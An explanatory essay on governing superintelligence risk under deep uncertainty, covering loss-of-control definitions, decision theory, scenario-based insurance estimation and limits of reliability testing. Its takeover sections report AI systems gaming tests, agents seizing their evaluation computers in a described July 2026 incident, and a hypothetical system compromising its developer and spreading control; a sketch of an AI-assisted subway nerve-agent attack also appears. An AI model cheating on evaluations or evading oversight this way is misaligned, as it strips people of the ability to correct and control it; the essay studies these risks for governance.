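# Governing Catastrophic Risk from Superintelligence under Deep Uncertainty and Scarce Data

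## What governing superintelligence means, and what deep uncertainty is

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task, from chess and programming to research, planning and persuasion. No such system exists as of October 2026, but *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) reports that leaders of major AI laboratories project one within years, and that more than 133,000 people have signed a statement calling for international action to prevent its uncontrolled development. The evidence about AI comes from weaker systems, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. People can only extrapolate from tests of these systems to superintelligence, which causes much of the difficulty in governing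 it.

A catastrophic risk is the possibility of very large harm across a society or the world. It is existential if humanity would die out or permanently lose its prospects. Nathan and Hyams (2021) make much the same distinction in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, where they describe hazards that are "ruinous, or terminal" to the whole of humanity. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be catastrophic but not existential, because the survivors could rebuild. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be existential even if it killed no one.

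Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes, but official and scholarly definitions differ. The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which systems must operate outside anyone's control and regaining control must be either extremely costly or impossible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), by Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, uses a looser one, under which control is lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. If a system behaves erratically but its owner can unplug it at any moment, the owner has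 lost control by the looser definition but not by the stricter one. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no sufficient basis, in AI research or in other safety-critical industries, for a common definition clear enough to act on. Putting the phrase into a statute therefore does little to settle which cases the law covers.

People could lose control of AI by passively ceding it or because AI systems actively undermine it, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both. In the passive case, firms and ministries hand over one decision after another, because their rivals do so or because the AI's advice has been good, until nobody understands the decisions well enough to take them back. In the active case, the system evades oversight. A test for deceptive behaviour might catch the active case but would miss the passive one.

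Loss of control would not necessarily lead to extinction. According to a footnote in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), if people cannot regain control, the results could range from dystopias to the complete marginalisation of humanity, and some would fall short of catastrophe. A catastrophe could also happen while people still control the AI. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) warns that frontier AI (the most advanced systems of the day) might help malicious people design biological weapons, and an obedient system could give that help.

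### The decision, and who takes it

A technology may bring very large benefits, such as the faster drug discovery and better materials that Carpenter and colleagues mention, and may also do irreversible harm. Those in charge can let developers build it, slow them down, or stop them, either permanently or until some condition is met. Building brings the benefits early but runs the full risk. Stopping gives up the benefits, including the lives that better medicine would have saved. Slowing gives up some benefit for some safety, provided that people use the extra time to make the systems safer. Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

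No single body decides how superintelligence is governed. Developers make the first choices, since they train and release the systems. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated Frontier AI Safety Frameworks in 2025. In these documents, a company sets out how it plans to manage the risks of more capable models. Most such measures were voluntary when they wrote, in February 2026, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of them into law. In California, for example, Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that frontier developers should identify and report, according to *The Loss of Control Playbook*. The European Union's Code of Practice requires providers to assess four systemic risks, one of which is loss of control. Rost notes that Britain's House of Lords debated a moratorium on superintelligence in early 2026. Internationally,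 governments have mostly sought information. The leaders who met at Bletchley Park in 2023 mandated the safety report that Bengio chairs, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to it. The report makes no specific policy recommendations.

Governance therefore has to include more than government. Nathan and Hyams use the word for problem-solving between public and private actors, so in 2019 and 2020 they interviewed 16 people from national governments, the United Nations, the European Commission, civil society and business. They found widespread doubt that existing arrangements would work. One interviewee, who had written AI policy, was not sure what the response to a large international crisis involving AI would be.

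Governing superintelligence might mean governing the people who build it or governing the system once built, and the second is much harder. Rost argues that theories of governance tacitly assume that governors and governed have roughly comparable powers of thought. A legislature can supervise a central bank because it can more or less follow what the bank is doing, judge the results and withdraw the mandate. Where the supervised agent understands its supervisors far better than they understand it, monitoring fails, and the other checks tend to fail too because they depend on the same ability to oversee. Rost is writing about an AI in a position of public authority, but the point about monitoring applies to any superintelligence that people intend to control. Developers, by contrast, are people whom officials can inspect, question and fine. Much of the governing must therefore happen before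 the system exists, when the governors know least about it.

### Ways of not knowing

How much people know depends on the kind of uncertainty they face. There is little ignorance about a fair die. Everyone can list the six faces and agrees that each has a one-in-six chance, so a casino can build a business on those odds.

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight described a harder situation, in which one can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. A new drug that nobody has taken is an example. As Carpenter and colleagues observe, doctors know what liver damage is and what follows from it. But they don't know how often this drug, at this dose, will cause it. Once trials have measured that frequency, doctors can assign a probability to the damage, as they can to a roll of the die.

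People may also disagree about the model, meaning what causes what. World3, the computer model behind the Club of Rome's study *The Limits to Growth*, could produce futures in which population and industry overshoot and collapse. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) reports critics' objection that the model represented foresight too crudely, since people who see a collapse coming may slow industrial growth or have fewer children. Two modellers could agree on every figure for the present day and still disagree about the next century because one includes a feedback that the other omits. Modellers ordinarily answer such a complaint by repeatedly comparing predictions with events, but Lempert and colleagues point out that nobody who models the long term can do this.

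Finally, the outcome that matters may be missing from everybody's list, a problem John Kay and Mervyn King named "radical uncertainty" in 2020. Carpenter and colleagues open their paper with the novelist Frederik Pohl's remark that good science fiction should predict the traffic jam and not just the car. Someone listing the dangers of the first motor cars would have thought of collisions and frightened horses. If they had never conceived of a traffic jam, they would have left it out, and the probabilities they gave the other outcomes would still have added up to one. Carpenter and colleagues hold that people assessing frontier AI are in the same position.

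Uncertainty can also be divided into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance variation, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. The same probability can reflect either or both. Suppose one coin is fair and another is biased to land heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with nothing to indicate which. The probability of heads on the first toss is 50% for both coins. If both land heads, the probability of another head is still 50% for the fair coin. For the biased coin, the probability that it favours heads rises from 50% to 80%, so the probability of another head is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. The uncertainty about the fair coin is all aleatoric, so more tosses cannot reduce it, whereas part of the uncertainty about the biased coin was epistemic and began to shrink with the first toss.

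Uncertainty about superintelligence is overwhelmingly epistemic, which means that knowledge can reduce it. We can learn a coin's bias by tossing it repeatedly, but we cannot learn this way when a trial may end in extinction. Even milder experiments run into this problem. Uuk and colleagues suggest that for the most dangerous properties of AI systems, responsible researchers may be structurally unable to produce evidence that holds outside the laboratory, because a realistic test would itself create the danger.

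### Deep uncertainty and its three parts

Lempert and colleagues define deep uncertainty as the condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of three things: the conceptual models that relate the forces driving the future, the probability distributions for the key variables in those models, and the value of the alternative outcomes. RAND, where they did their study, keeps all three on its current page *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, with small changes of wording.

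"Cannot agree" should cover only disagreements that the available evidence cannot settle. Otherwise a stubborn minority could make any question deeply uncertain, even the shape of the earth. Lempert and colleagues address this in a footnote. Evidence can sometimes narrow expectations enough to convince any reasonable party. They think this might happen for a physical quantity such as the climate's sensitivity to greenhouse gases, but cannot happen for others, such as the chance that new technology will make cutting emissions much cheaper. Whether superintelligence meets the definition should be judged on this narrower reading.

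The part about models holds fairly clearly. Bengio and colleagues think AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. Whether that feedback exists and how strong it is are questions about structure, like the dispute over foresight in World3. The passive and active routes to loss of control are also separate causal models with different variables. Many researchers do accept the argument from instrumental convergence, which holds that a sufficiently goal-directed agent will tend to gather resources and resist interference because these help with almost any aim. But they have no superintelligence on which to test how far it applies.

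Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 recent empirical studies bearing on eight properties that might contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, but declined to give probabilities. Three of them independently rated how well each study measured what it claimed to measure, how much of the property it covered, and whether its findings would hold in the world at large. They rated six of the properties "weakly plausible", autonomous replication "speculative", and situational awareness (roughly, a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) "weakly implausible". They insist that these labels describe the strength and direction of the evidence, not likelihood. The labels also depend on how the studies are scored: situational awareness drops to "highly implausible" under stricter scoring and could rise to "weakly plausible" under more generous scoring.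 The systems tested date from mid-2025 at the latest, and no study scored high on whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory. It is hard to see how anyone could use this evidence to reach an agreed probability that a superintelligence would escape control. Measuring how often a present-day system cheats on a given test involves only ordinary uncertainty, but it does not give that probability.

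Deep uncertainty includes disagreement about values, which remains even though nearly everyone ranks extinction last, because the decision also depends on how much worse they think extinction is than the other outcomes. Suppose that building superintelligence yields a benefit *B* if all goes well and a loss *L* if it ends in catastrophe, that the chance of catastrophe is *p*, and that not building yields nothing either way. Building then has the higher expected value when (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pL*, or equivalently when *p* is less than *B*/(*B* + *L*). Someone who thinks the loss is 99 times as large as the benefit will build if the risk is under 1%. Someone who also counts the generations who would never be born might put the loss at 9,999 times the benefit, and will then build only if the risk is under 0.01%. At a risk of 0.5%, the first person would build and the second would not,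 even if they agreed on every fact and probability.

Such differences exist. Nathan and Hyams cite philosophers who see a very strong moral reason to attend to how our actions affect future generations, and also research suggesting that the general public does not regard the end of humankind as uniquely bad compared with lesser catastrophes. There is also no agreed ranking of the futures in which people live on, perhaps comfortably, under systems they can no longer correct. So the third part holds as well, though it applies mainly to how much worse one outcome is than another, and much less to which outcome is worst.

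### Ellsberg's urn

Unknown odds might still make no difference to how one ought to choose. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, tested this idea in 1961 with an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion you don't know. You draw one ball, and you choose between bets A and B and then, separately, between bets C and D.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) | Chance of winning |
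|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | nothing | nothing | 1/3 |
| B | nothing | $100 | nothing | between 0 and 2/3 |
| C | $100 | nothing | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| D | nothing | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer A to B and also prefer D to C. Each choice looks sensible, but no set of probabilities fits both. If you prefer A to B because you think it is more likely to pay, you must think red is more likely than black. If you prefer D to C for the same reason, you must think "black or yellow" is more likely than "red or yellow". Yellow appears on both sides, so you must also think black is more likely than red, which is a contradiction whatever you believe about the proportion of black to yellow balls.

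The two favoured bets both have known odds. B is as good a bet as A on any neutral view of the urn, because if you have no reason to expect more black balls than yellow, black averages out at 30 balls, the same as red. Lower odds therefore don't explain the choice of A and D. People seem to be responding to how little they know about the odds, or perhaps to the worst case for each of the other bets, which is a zero chance of winning for B and only a one in three chance for C. An official who avoids a technology with unknown risks, but accepts another whose known risks are no smaller on average, is choosing in the same way.

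The urn is still a mild case of uncertainty. Someone could empty it and count the balls, everybody agrees on how urns work, and nobody expects to draw a ball of some other color, such as green.

### The Bayesian objection

A follower of Leonard Savage will say that people who choose A and D have made a mistake. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage set out conditions for rational preference and proved that anyone who meets them acts as though they assign a probability to every event and a utility to every outcome, and choose the option with the highest expected utility. One of these conditions, the sure-thing principle, applies to the urn: if two options give the same result in some event, that event should not affect the choice between them. Yellow pays nothing under both A and B, and $100 under both C and D, so it should not affect either choice. Without yellow, the choice between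 C and D is the same as the choice between A and B.

On this view, the idea of "unknown odds" is confused, because probabilities are a person's own degrees of belief and can be found out. An analyst can offer an official a choice between a prize if a certain AI system fails a safety test and the same prize if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is red. The analyst then varies the number of red balls until the official does not care which offer she gets. If that happens at 15 red balls, her probability that the system fails is 15%, even though nobody has measured a frequency. This method does not quite work for extinction, as no one would be around to collect the prize, but a Savagean would infer the probability from a choice of policy instead. If the loss is 99 times the benefit, a government that permits building superintelligence acts as though the risk were below 1%, and a government that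 forbids it acts as though the risk were above 1%. A government that refuses to name its figure still relies on one, but others cannot check it.

This is a strong argument, and the urn does not defeat it, because a choice isn't rational just because people make it. Ellsberg reported that Savage himself, when tested, wanted to stand by choices that broke the sure-thing principle, which is embarrassing but does not refute the argument. Lempert and colleagues concede most of it, accepting that if the argument's assumptions hold, no other method of deciding is logically consistent.

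They deny that this helps when the decision belongs to many parties. Savage's theorem is about one agent, whose probabilities must be consistent with one another but can start almost anywhere. Suppose one ministry puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 10%. Both are coherent, but on the figures above the first will build and the second will not. If they then see evidence that is three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not, Bayes' rule moves the first ministry to about 0.3% and the second to 25%. Both have updated correctly, and they still disagree about what to do. Moving the first ministry over the 1% line would take evidence about ten times as likely under catastrophe as without it. The ministries would also have to agree that the evidence was that strong, and people with different models will not agree on that. Their opinions would eventually converge with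 plentiful data, but data about superintelligence is scarce.

Parties to a dispute also have interests, and Lempert and colleagues expect them to choose the subjective probabilities that best support the position they already hold, whether for ideological, financial or other reasons. When the evidence permits a wide range of probabilities, nobody can show that they chose theirs in bad faith. Estimates may vary even when people are sincere. Rost cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved from the mid-2050s to the late 2060s depending on how the question was asked. If a rule depended on such an estimate, rewording the survey could change the rule's result.

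One can accept Savage's view that a rational minister has a probability, and that she would do well to write it down and check whether her other opinions fit with it. But another minister need not accept that probability, and the first may change hers within a year, so a policy meant to bind both of them needs some other basis. Lempert and colleagues would look for policies that do tolerably well across a wide range of plausible futures, whatever odds each minister gives those futures. A Bayesian can fairly reply that somebody has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include, and that leaving a future out means treating its probability as zero.

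## Describing catastrophes that have never happened

An analyst can assign a probability only to an outcome she can describe. The event space is her list of possible outcomes, and an outcome missing from it doesn't affect her results, however likely it is. This list is short and nearly complete for most dangerous products, but people have to imagine much of it for superintelligence.

### Why a probability needs an event

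Doctors can measure how often a new drug damages the liver because they can detect the damage with laboratory tests or a scan, count the cases, and divide by the number of patients. According to Carpenter and colleagues, medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary, tests and reporting systems this requires. Nobody has anything similar for AI catastrophes. For example, "an AI system helps someone make a biological weapon" doesn't specify the weapon, how the attacker would use it, or how large the losses would be. Two experts who both put the risk of "an AI catastrophe" at 5% may have different events in mind, so their agreement means little until somebody fills in such details.

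The analyst could add a line to her list for "anything else", so that her probabilities covered everything that might happen. But she could not say how large the loss would be, what evidence should change its probability, or what an official should do about it. Carpenter and colleagues draw on Patrick Billingsley's textbook *Probability and Measure* to argue that probabilities require events that someone can state and that do not overlap. They concede that some theorists, such as Bruno de Finetti, would not accept Billingsley's formulation, but the practical problems with "anything else" remain whether or not it is accepted.

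People without a list of possible catastrophes tend to make one from memory. The writer Nassim Taleb calls this the Lucretius problem, the tendency to believe that nothing can happen that is worse than what already has. Zack Korman, a cybersecurity entrepreneur, comes close to this belief when he tells Shapira, in *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, that history is full of stories about how things could have gone badly and never did. But only survivors can consult that history, so it would contain no extinction whether the past dangers were small or large. Korman's better argument is that lesser disasters would come first and give people a chance to stop the technology. Whether that would happen depends on how a catastrophe unfolds, so judging his argument requires describing some possible catastrophes.

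### Frequency and loss

Insurers split catastrophic risk into how often events happen and how much each one costs. Carpenter and colleagues start from the simplest model of this kind, the compound Poisson process, in which the total loss up to time *t* is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of events by time t, which arrive at random at a constant average rate λ. Each Z is the loss from one event, drawn independently from the same distribution *G*. If events arrive once in 50 years on average and cost $100 billion on average, the expected loss is $2 billion a year. The calculation is easy given λ and *G*, but nobody can specify *G* without some idea of what goes wrong.

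A rough idea leaves *G* very wide. In *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Gilman asked the computer scientist Stuart Russell what an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl might look like. Russell suggested an engineered pathogen, or a cyberattack that blacks out a whole country or paralyses its banks and markets for weeks. He estimated that Chernobyl killed about 4,000 people and cost a trillion dollars in today's terms, and that COVID killed 20 million people and cost 16 trillion dollars. If "AI disaster" can mean a disaster on either scale, the number of deaths varies by a factor of 5,000.

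The formula also allows for a second event after the first, so it suits catastrophes that people survive rather than extinction, which can happen only once. Carpenter and colleagues also assume a finite average loss, so someone would have to assign a finite loss to extinction before the formula could include it.

### The bomb in Atlanta

American insurers already estimate losses from an attack that has never happened. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act requires them to work through hypothetical cases, and in one, a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning. A hundred pounds of TNT scatter 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium-137 within 200 metres, and a light wind carries it about 10 kilometres to the northeast. Each insurer must estimate its losses from property damage, interrupted business and the medical costs of workers in the affected area. Because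 the case specifies the street corner and the wind direction, an insurer can look up which of its customers are in that area.

Carpenter and colleagues want institutions to repeatedly describe AI catastrophes that have never happened, a practice they call dark speculation. They sort catastrophic events into three groups: those people have observed, those people have only imagined, and those known only to God. Each new scenario moves an event from the third group to the second. They assume that nobody forgets an imagined event, so the second group grows with every round.

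A round begins when an agency, which might be an insurer, a non-profit or a government body, writes a scenario. The scenario names the people and machines involved and sets out what each does, in order. Ideally it includes an action without which the catastrophe would not have happened, so that officials can see where to intervene. The agency passes the scenario to a separate community of underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers. They estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. The agency combines their estimates with the record of real events, publishes the result and starts another scenario.

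The Atlanta case is only a partial precedent for this, because it covers the losses from a bomb but not its likelihood. Estimating losses from a specified explosion in a specified place is a hard but familiar job for an insurer. For AI catastrophes, underwriters would also have to estimate the frequency, and they lack the data to do so.

### What the estimator adds

An analyst who uses only observed events estimates their annual frequency as *N*/*T*, the number of events divided by the years of observation. She multiplies this by the average loss from those events to get the expected annual loss. The estimated variance of the frequency, which measures its uncertainty, is the frequency estimate divided by *T*. For a catastrophe that has never happened, *N* is zero, so the estimated frequency and variance are both zero, which implies no uncertainty even though there are no events to estimate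 from.

Carpenter and colleagues add the imagined events, each with the underwriters' estimates of frequency and loss. They then suppose that an analyst who does not speculate would still notice an imagined risk with some probability π, perhaps from reading the newspapers. On average, her estimate of the annual loss from that risk is lower than theirs by (1 − π) × frequency × loss. Suppose the underwriters expect an attack once in 500 years, with a loss of $200 billion, which averages $400 million a year. If π is one quarter, her estimate is lower by $300 million a year on average, and if π is zero, by the full $400 million.

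This "bias" is the distance from the underwriters' estimate, however, which may itself be wrong. If the attack would really happen once in 50,000 years, the true figure is $4 million a year. The underwriters' estimate is then $396 million too high, while that of the analyst who ignored the attack is $4 million too low. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated losses but assume that these errors average out to zero. Their model therefore shows that adding a positive loss raises the estimated total. Whether the total moves closer to the truth depends on how well underwriters judge the frequency of things that have never happened. The model cannot show how well they do this, and Carpenter and colleagues say the best way to find out whether speculation is worth doing is to try it.

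They add that, unlike caesium, a misaligned AI system (one whose aims conflict with those of its builders) might learn which attacks people had imagined and prepared for, and choose another. They suggest keeping some scenarios secret for this reason, though secrecy would make the scenarios harder for others to check and improve.

### A sudden takeover

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, described an AI takeover in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. In the version he published with Wiblin, he defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, as humans do today. Someone trying to stop them would have as little chance as one person trying to stop the US military.

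Christiano's story begins with training, where developers reward AI systems for high scores and the systems learn to cheat when cheating raises the score. When developers penalise this, the systems sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. In the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI ended up controlling the computers that ran their evaluation. Christiano thinks the attack followed almost the whole course of a takeover attempt, and that it mainly lacked agents that saw people as obstacles and had the ambition to take over completely.

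*On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on a later interview, extends the same scenario to a much stronger system. If its task is hard enough, the system does best by seizing control of the grading. The developer would object, so the system compromises the whole company, if possible without anyone noticing. It then has a reason to extend its control to stop outsiders from reversing this. By that stage the company might be unable to afford a clean-up, or might not survive the attempt. On the wider conflict, BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano expects powerful systems to be capable of cyberattacks, manipulation campaigns, new weapons and the seizure of robots and infrastructure.

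The story could also stop early, and thezvi lists several ways. The system might take its high score and pursue nothing more, it might hold back because of the risks, or people might notice while they can still reverse the damage. Doubters are most likely to reject the step from controlling a company's computers to controlling a country. July's attack also provides the least evidence for that step, since those agents did not attempt it.

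### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a catastrophe that could happen without an attack, and without any AI system deceiving anyone or wanting power. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to take part. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has to keep them reasonably content. If AI does most of the work, including that of officials and soldiers, the government can ignore its citizens and still function. Citizens may still vote, but they can no longer back up the vote by withholding their labour. Losing influence in one area also weakens people in the others, because those who hold economic power influence culture and politics.

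In Christiano's story, the warning signs are incidents in which a system cheats on a test, hides what it did or gains access that nobody gave it. To detect gradual disempowerment, an observer would have to watch slow trends in measures such as the share of national income that goes to wages, or the number of official decisions that a person could still understand and reverse. Each step would look like an improvement at the time, because the new system would be cheaper or better than the people it replaced.

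The point of no return also differs. In a takeover, it comes when the systems can defeat any attempt to shut them down, perhaps within days of the first break-in. In a gradual loss, it comes when people can no longer run their institutions without AI and have nothing left to bargain with. People may not be able to tell when that happened, even afterwards.

A rule designed for one of these can therefore miss the other. California's requirement that developers report critical safety incidents could reveal an attempted takeover, but a ministry that lawfully hands its decisions to AI one after another, with good results, has no incident to report. A legal limit on how many decisions a ministry may hand over would slow that process, but it would not stop a system from seizing its developer's computers before any ministry has bought it.

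Current practice focuses more on sudden events than gradual ones. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, and lists only the sudden kind among the risks that motivate the tests leading developers typically run on their models. Dark speculation has the same gap, because Carpenter and colleagues divide losses into slow changes and sudden jumps and deliberately estimate only the jumps. A team could follow their procedure exactly and never record a gradual loss of human influence.

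### From hazard to harm

A classification of risks can expose gaps like this one. Chin asks seven questions about each risk:

- whether anyone intends the harm;
- whether the AI causes it by succeeding or by failing;
- whether humans, AI or both bring it about;
- whether one agent or several are involved;
- whether the causes run in a straight line or feed back on one another;
- whether the harm spreads beyond those involved;
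- whether it comes directly or as a consequence of some earlier effect.

A team that found all its scenarios involved a malicious actor and a linear chain of causes would know to write one with neither. Classifying scenarios still requires judgement. Chin, for example, classes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk as mostly confined to those directly involved, which is hard to accept for a contagious pathogen.

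A classification helps people find scenarios, and a causal pathway shows them where they could interrupt one. Chin's pathways run from a hazard (a potential source of harm) through an event to its consequences. For chemical and biological weapons, the hazard is the model's capability, because the same knowledge can be used in medicine or to kill people. Carpenter and colleagues describe a scenario that fits this scheme, in which a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. The table adds possible countermeasures, including some from Carpenter and colleagues.

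| Stage | What happens | What might stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | An AI model can design toxic molecules | The developer removes or restricts the capability |
| Request | A terrorist asks for a cheap, lethal compound, and the model complies | The model refuses, or a monitoring system alerts the authorities |
| Production | The terrorist gets into a laboratory and makes the compound | Security agencies watch supplies and access to laboratories |
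| Event | The terrorist leaves traces of it in 20 subway cars | Officials warn passengers or close the lines |
| Consequence | 5,000 people ride in those cars before the system shuts down | Faster detection and treatment reduce the deaths |

Every stage before the harm has to succeed, so halving the chance of any one stage halves the chance of the whole sequence. Officials can then compare countermeasures by cost without knowing the overall probability. This comparison does not work for gradual disempowerment, which has many routes that reinforce one another, so blocking one leaves the rest open. For causes of that kind, Chin recommends Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which engineers study how the parts of a system interact, because parts that each work as intended can still combine to cause an accident.

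### The conjunction objection

Adding detail to a story tends to make it feel more believable, but it also makes the story less likely to come true. Under the conjunction rule of probability, two things together can never be more likely than either of them alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 20% chance that a terrorist asks an AI model how to make a nerve agent in the next ten years, a 50% chance that the model then complies, a 20% chance that he then manages to make the compound, and a 50% chance that he then releases it. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 1%. If one in ten such attacks would take place in New York, the chance of the sequence ending there is 0.1%. Readers may well find the New York version more convincing, though, because they can picture the scene.

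Experts make this mistake too. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the break would also occur. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though both events together were less likely than the break alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine.

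Carpenter and colleagues come closest to a reply when they discuss a scenario so frightening that it might lead a regulator to ban a technology needlessly. The underwriters do not write the scenarios, so they can treat each one sceptically and assign it a low frequency. In the model, the more the writers exaggerate, the lower the frequency the underwriters assign. But Carpenter and colleagues assume this scepticism without deriving or testing it. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters had not written the stories they judged either, and the stories still misled them. Separating writers from underwriters removes the influence of a writer's attachment to her own scenario, but the scenario is just as vivid to the underwriters.

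A better defence treats the scenario as a sample from a class of similar attacks. The insurers use it to learn roughly what such an attack would cost, and Carpenter and colleagues expect richer scenarios to reduce the error in those estimates. The frequency should be estimated for the whole class. Nobody needs the probability that a bomb will explode at that corner of Atlanta at 11 o'clock on that Tuesday, which is practically zero. The researcher Carl Shulman reasons in much the same way about AI takeover in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a conversation with Patel. He suggests that if an outcome is likely, it should not be hard to draw sample stories of how it happens, even though none of them will be the true one.

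A type of catastrophe can be much more likely than any single scenario that leads to it. If 30 independent routes to catastrophe each have a 1% chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 26%, so it would be a serious mistake to dismiss the catastrophe because each story about it seems far-fetched. But if vivid stories led underwriters to put each route at 5%, their combined estimate would be about 79%. They can catch some of this error by estimating the probability of the broad event before reading any stories, for example "an AI-assisted chemical attack that kills more than a thousand people", and then checking that the scenarios within it do not add up to more.

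## What can be observed before a catastrophe

No AI takeover has happened, so underwriters cannot estimate how often takeovers occur by counting past ones. They can look at the tests AI systems have passed, incidents that stopped short of catastrophe, and humanity's survival so far. All of this is evidence, but a long run without a failure rules out less than people tend to expect.

### The rule of three

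Suppose an AI system completes *n* tasks without a failure. If every task independently carries the same unknown chance *p* of failure, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An analyst can ask how high *p* could be before the record became surprising, counting anything with a chance below 5% as surprising. The limit is the value of *p* at which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this 95% upper bound on the failure rate the rule of three. For example, if a drug has killed none of the 300 patients who took it, it might still kill one patient in a hundred.

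Suppose a regulator will license an AI agent only if it causes a serious accident in fewer than one task in a million. Setting 3/*n* to one in a million shows that the agent must complete about three million tasks without a failure, and those tasks must be representative of the ones it will do in use. If it fails once, it needs about 4.7 million. Even one in a million would be too high a failure rate for a popular product. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models in use process billions of queries a day. At that rate, a billion queries would produce about 1,000 failures.

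### How far testing can go

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a common requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

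They then consider an observer with no prior opinion who has watched a system run for *t₀* hours without failing. Her probability that it will run for another *t* hours is *t₀*/(*t₀* + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, she should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000. To give even odds of another billion hours, she would have to watch it run for a billion, or about 114,000 years. She could start with a more favourable opinion, but then most of her confidence would come from that opinion. In one of their examples, an observer who tests for 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million more must have held essentially that belief before she began.

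In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. They allow an exception for systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait falls to 16 days. But testers must also decide whether each answer was right, which can take far longer than producing it. This is a serious obstacle to testing an AI that does weeks of research at a time.

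Fixing faults as they cause failures makes a system more reliable, but with diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini tracked a command and control program whose developers fixed a fault after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that rarely cause failures remain. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair may also introduce a new fault, so the record from before the repair is weaker evidence of how reliable the system is afterwards. Similarly, an AI model retrained after a failure is a changed model with only a short record of its own.

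Littlewood and Strigini accept that testing can still support modest claims about reliability, and Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) shows that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case. Regulators can learn from tests that an agent rarely deletes the wrong file, but the tolerable rate of catastrophes is much lower than the tolerable rate of such mistakes.

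### Why AI tests are weaker still

The rule of three requires independent trials. Suppose testers generate their three million tasks from 3,000 templates, with 1,000 variants of each, and the agent handles all variants of a template the same way. They then have only 3,000 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 1,000 instead of one in a million. Adding a second AI to check the first also helps less than it seems to, because their failures are not independent. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same job. The programs tended to fail on the same difficult inputs, so combining them improved reliability much less than independence would imply.

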